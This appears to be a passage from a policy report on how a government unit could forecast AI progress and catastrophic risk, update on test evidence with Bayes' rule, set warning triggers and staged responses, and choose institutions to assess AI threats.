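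The experts were much more worried than the superforecasters. In the results introduced by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

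By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability that each group had given to AI results that came true:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
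| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both were too optimistic about the climate questions, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

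Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple formulas, one based on no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

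The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That should not reassure a unit much, because a formula that predicts no catastrophe every year will be right until the first one occurs.

### The expert panel on AI

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, so it can show whether individuals change their minds.

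Panellists have also underestimated AI. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader noted below the post that earlier models had already solved three between them.

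An AI model came close to experts' year-end forecast for METR's time horizon within weeks. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

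The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for this was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026.

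Todd sits on the panel and also grades his own forecasts. He had given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. He thinks the leaders of AI companies did better than most forecasters, and that anyone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

He traces his early errors to two habits that an analyst could easily avoid. He put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of success. An analyst who treats the first rise as two percentage points will expect the next step to reach 6% rather than about 8%.

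The record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in another survey most median forecasts for the year were close. The bad miss was on a cyber security benchmark, the one a threat-monitoring unit would have cared about most. Forecasters underestimated it by 20 points, partly because they hadn't extended the trend.

A unit could reasonably assume that a dangerous capability will arrive earlier than the median expert expects, but it shouldn't assume the same about harm. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. How much damage AI does also depends on who uses it and how well others defend themselves, and rapid gains on benchmarks provide little evidence about either.

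Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast measures. The institute reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of rapid AI progress. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of panellists will recognise it if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. They should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows which question the panellists thought they were answering.

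Precise questions can also exclude relevant events. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government acted against Mythos and Fable 5, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Forecasting a catastrophe

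The same survey asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or beat the best people at most work:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
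| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That fits the two later dates, but the risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high with rapid progress, and a unit can do more about the 2030 risk than about the later ones.

In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Those who were more worried about catastrophe were about as accurate as those who were less worried. The tournament therefore gives no support for finding the people who forecast AI progress best and adopting their view of catastrophe.

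Such disagreements also take too long to settle when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year and another thinks 1%. The first forecaster's estimate implies a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second's implies 90%, so ten such years would favour the first by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the first by 20 to 1. A tenfold disagreement about risk can therefore last for the whole career of everyone involved, even if they are all willing to learn.

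AI models now make forecasts too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of professionals scored higher than a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. In September the institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts from four leading models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models' median forecast is a 0.47% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with 0.3% and 2% from the human experts.

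These forecasts cost little to produce, and the institute can update them whenever the news changes, which helps it spot a sudden rise. But the models are known for forecasting well on ordinary questions that are settled quickly, and Alexander says researchers still need to find out how far that skill extends. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were also trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had worked separately.

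Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, so a unit that prepares for those will learn within a few years whether the experts were roughly right.

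### Updating on new evidence

The unit takes its starting probability, or prior, from a forecast, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much each new piece of evidence should change it. All the figures in the following illustration are invented.

Suppose a unit thinks there is a 5% chance that a new open-weight model would let criminals shut down hospital networks. It has a fairly good test, which catches 80% of real threats and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless models. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models would be dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability from 5% to about 30%, and the alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

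The calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the threat isn't. For a positive result here, it is 80%/10%, or 8. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%. For a negative result, the ratio is 20%/90%, or 0.22.

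| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 5% |
| One positive | 8 | 30% |
| Two independent positives | 64 | 77% |
| One positive and a second that largely repeats it | 12 | 39% |
| One positive and one independent negative | 1.8 | 9% |
| One negative | 0.22 | 1% |

The third and fourth rows both describe two positive results, yet one probability is almost twice the other. Independent here means that the second test wouldn't be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose a second evaluator uses many of the first one's questions. If the threat is real, the second evaluator agrees 90% of the time. If the first alarm was false because of a bad question, the second evaluator repeats the mistake 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the second result is then only 90%/60%, or 1.5.

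Counting sources therefore misleads. Ten newspaper articles about one test add no evidence beyond the test itself, so the probability of the threat stays at 30%. An analyst who treated them as ten independent positives would be almost certain of the threat. Counting also misleads when one result is positive and one is negative. Together they nearly double the threat's initial probability, because a positive result from this test is stronger evidence than a negative one.

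Governments have made this mistake with terrible results. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission later found that almost all the information came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Before the speech, American intelligence officers had marked another of the four as a fabricator.

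A unit can avoid double-counting evidence by recording where the data behind each report came from, as well as who published it. It would then count CAISI's and AISI's matching results for GLM-5.2 as nearly two pieces of evidence, but two estimates based on the same leaked memo as little more than one.

The method's weak point is the likelihood ratio. There have been too few AI catastrophes to measure how often a test catches them, so the 80% detection rate and the 10% false-alarm rate will be judgements. If the false-alarm rate were 20% instead, the first positive result would raise the probability to only 17%. An analyst should therefore give the minister a range and say which assumption it depends on most.

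### Indicators and triggers

Before evidence arrives, officials can choose indicators, which are specific observations to look for, and set a threshold for each that triggers a response. If they wait to see the evidence before deciding what would alarm them, they will find it easy to explain away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends a small set of indicators, each tied to a decision, covering how quickly AI spreads, how long it can work alone, how much it contributes to AI research, and whether new capabilities have dangerous uses. It also suggests asking people what evidence would change their minds and whether they expect it to arrive in time to act.

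A usable entry states the test, the result that triggers action, who must act and by when. It might read: "If an open-weight model completes AISI's simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts, AISI tells the National Cyber Security Centre within a day, and the centre tells hospitals within a week which equipment to disconnect." The entry should also state the computing budget and whether cheating counts, since either can change the result.

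The threshold has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins, or defenders will have no time. If an attack requires tasks of length *R*, ability doubles every *d* months and defenders need *n* months, the trigger should be at:

trigger length = *R* / 2^(*n*/*d*)

Suppose an attack requires 40 hours of skilled work, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every five months, and preparation takes six months. The warning should then trigger when systems can complete tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours. If the doubling time is three months, the trigger falls to ten hours. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes 12 hours, so AISI could measure the ten-hour trigger but not the 17-hour one. A unit that chose 17 hours would need to commission longer tasks before it could use this indicator.

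The response can also come in stages. The earlier rule, that a unit should warn when the probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), applies separately to each one. Here *F* is the extra cost of the step if the alarm is false and *M* is the extra loss it prevents if the threat is real. For the hospital example, again with invented figures:

| Step, on top of those above it | Cost if false | Loss prevented if real | Take it above |
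|---|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals privately | £20 million | £1 billion | 2% |
| Repair weak equipment as an emergency | £500 million | £4 billion | 11% |
| Disconnect hospitals from the internet for a week | £4 billion | £6 billion | 40% |

At the starting probability of 5%, the unit would already warn the hospitals. One negative test would lower the probability to 1%, and the unit would take no further action. One positive test would justify the repairs. A second positive result would raise the probability to 77% if the evaluator worked independently, but only to 39%, just below the level for disconnecting anything, if the evaluator mostly repeated the first test. If the unit mistook a repeated test for an independent one, it would disconnect every hospital in the country for a week when the threat was probably not real.

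### For and against acting on weak evidence

Defences take time to build, and a government that waits for proof of a threat may not get it until disaster strikes. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this argument to an administration that dislikes regulation. It adds that an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

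Jen Easterly led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025. Her article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) argues from three past disasters in which somebody had the information but the institution didn't act. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FBI memo noted suspicious students at Arizona flight schools. Engineers warned about the space shuttle Challenger's seals before it exploded, and analysts had predicted that a tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima.

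Those examples all come from disasters. False alarms, such as a memo about a suspicious flight student who was only learning to fly, are forgotten. A fair count would include them, and some did harm. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. No pandemic came, hundreds of people developed a paralysing illness called Guillain-Barré syndrome, and the government stopped the programme in December. Reviewers later criticised officials for deciding in a single step both to make the vaccine and to use it, when they could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak.

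A warning can also lose credibility for political reasons, even when the evidence is sound. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), while the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. An American unit might soften a warning about loss of control to keep its budget, whereas a European unit would be tempted to overstate the danger because an alarming report would help its government's diplomacy.

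The staged approach resolves much of this. A private warning or another round of tests does little harm if the danger isn't real, so weak evidence is enough to justify either. Taking a widely used model off the market requires much better evidence. Egan and colleagues also recommend writing contingency plans for particular AI scenarios. A plan makes a false alarm less harmful because officials know what to do and when to stop. It also lets them wait longer and still act in time.

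### Who should make the judgement

The evidence is currently scattered among companies, testing bodies and intelligence agencies, and somebody has to bring it together. Three American proposals would do this, and the EU already has a scientific panel with the legal power to issue warnings.

Hersman models her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, with security-cleared staff from companies and government working together. She says the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes designating a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". Easterly proposes an AI risks council where the leaders of AI companies and the intelligence agencies would meet every week. Under the AI Act, the EU's panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level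 or belongs in the law's most strictly regulated class.

| Body | Evidence that reaches it | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat fusion centre | Classified intelligence, and companies' reports of suspicious users, risky outputs and test findings | No named official |
| Federal fusion point | Whatever risk information agencies and companies supply | Depends on the office chosen |
| Weekly risks council | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities and intelligence on foreign models | One senior White House official |
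| EU scientific panel | Members' own expertise, and company documents if the Commission agrees to request them | The Commission, which may act but doesn't have to |

Hersman's centre would have the richest evidence, particularly on biological weapons, which she wants it to take on first. Companies would learn which threats are real, and the government would learn what suspicious users ask for. The main objection is secrecy. Only a few people, all US citizens, would be cleared to see the evidence, so most of those who could repair a hospital network or refuse a suspicious laboratory order would never see it. Hersman proposes issuing versions at lower levels of classification, which would help if someone wrote them quickly. Companies would also help run the centre, even though it would judge how dangerous their products are.

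The government could set up a federal fusion point more quickly by giving the job to an existing office. Egan and colleagues had already proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. But naming a lead agency doesn't oblige the NSA to share what it knows, or anyone to act on what the office reports. The Medicare breach shows what can happen when a warning goes to an address that no one is responsible for.

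Easterly's council deals with that problem best. After each meeting it would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. She says this would need no new agency or law. The objection is that she wants the council to ask what the most dangerous plausible story behind the signals could be, and adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to be true. If the council met 52 times a year and had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time, the official would get two or three false alarms a year. Easterly does want each assessment to set out the evidence for and against, but it should also give a probability, so that someone can check after a year how often the council was right.

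The EU panel is the most independent of the four, because its members work for neither the companies nor the security services. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By early December, there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert. It may still have issued one, because the article of the Act that creates the alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them.

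No alert has been made public, but Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. The main objection to the alert is that the Commission can receive one and do nothing. If several arrive together, it may have little choice but to do nothing, because the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).
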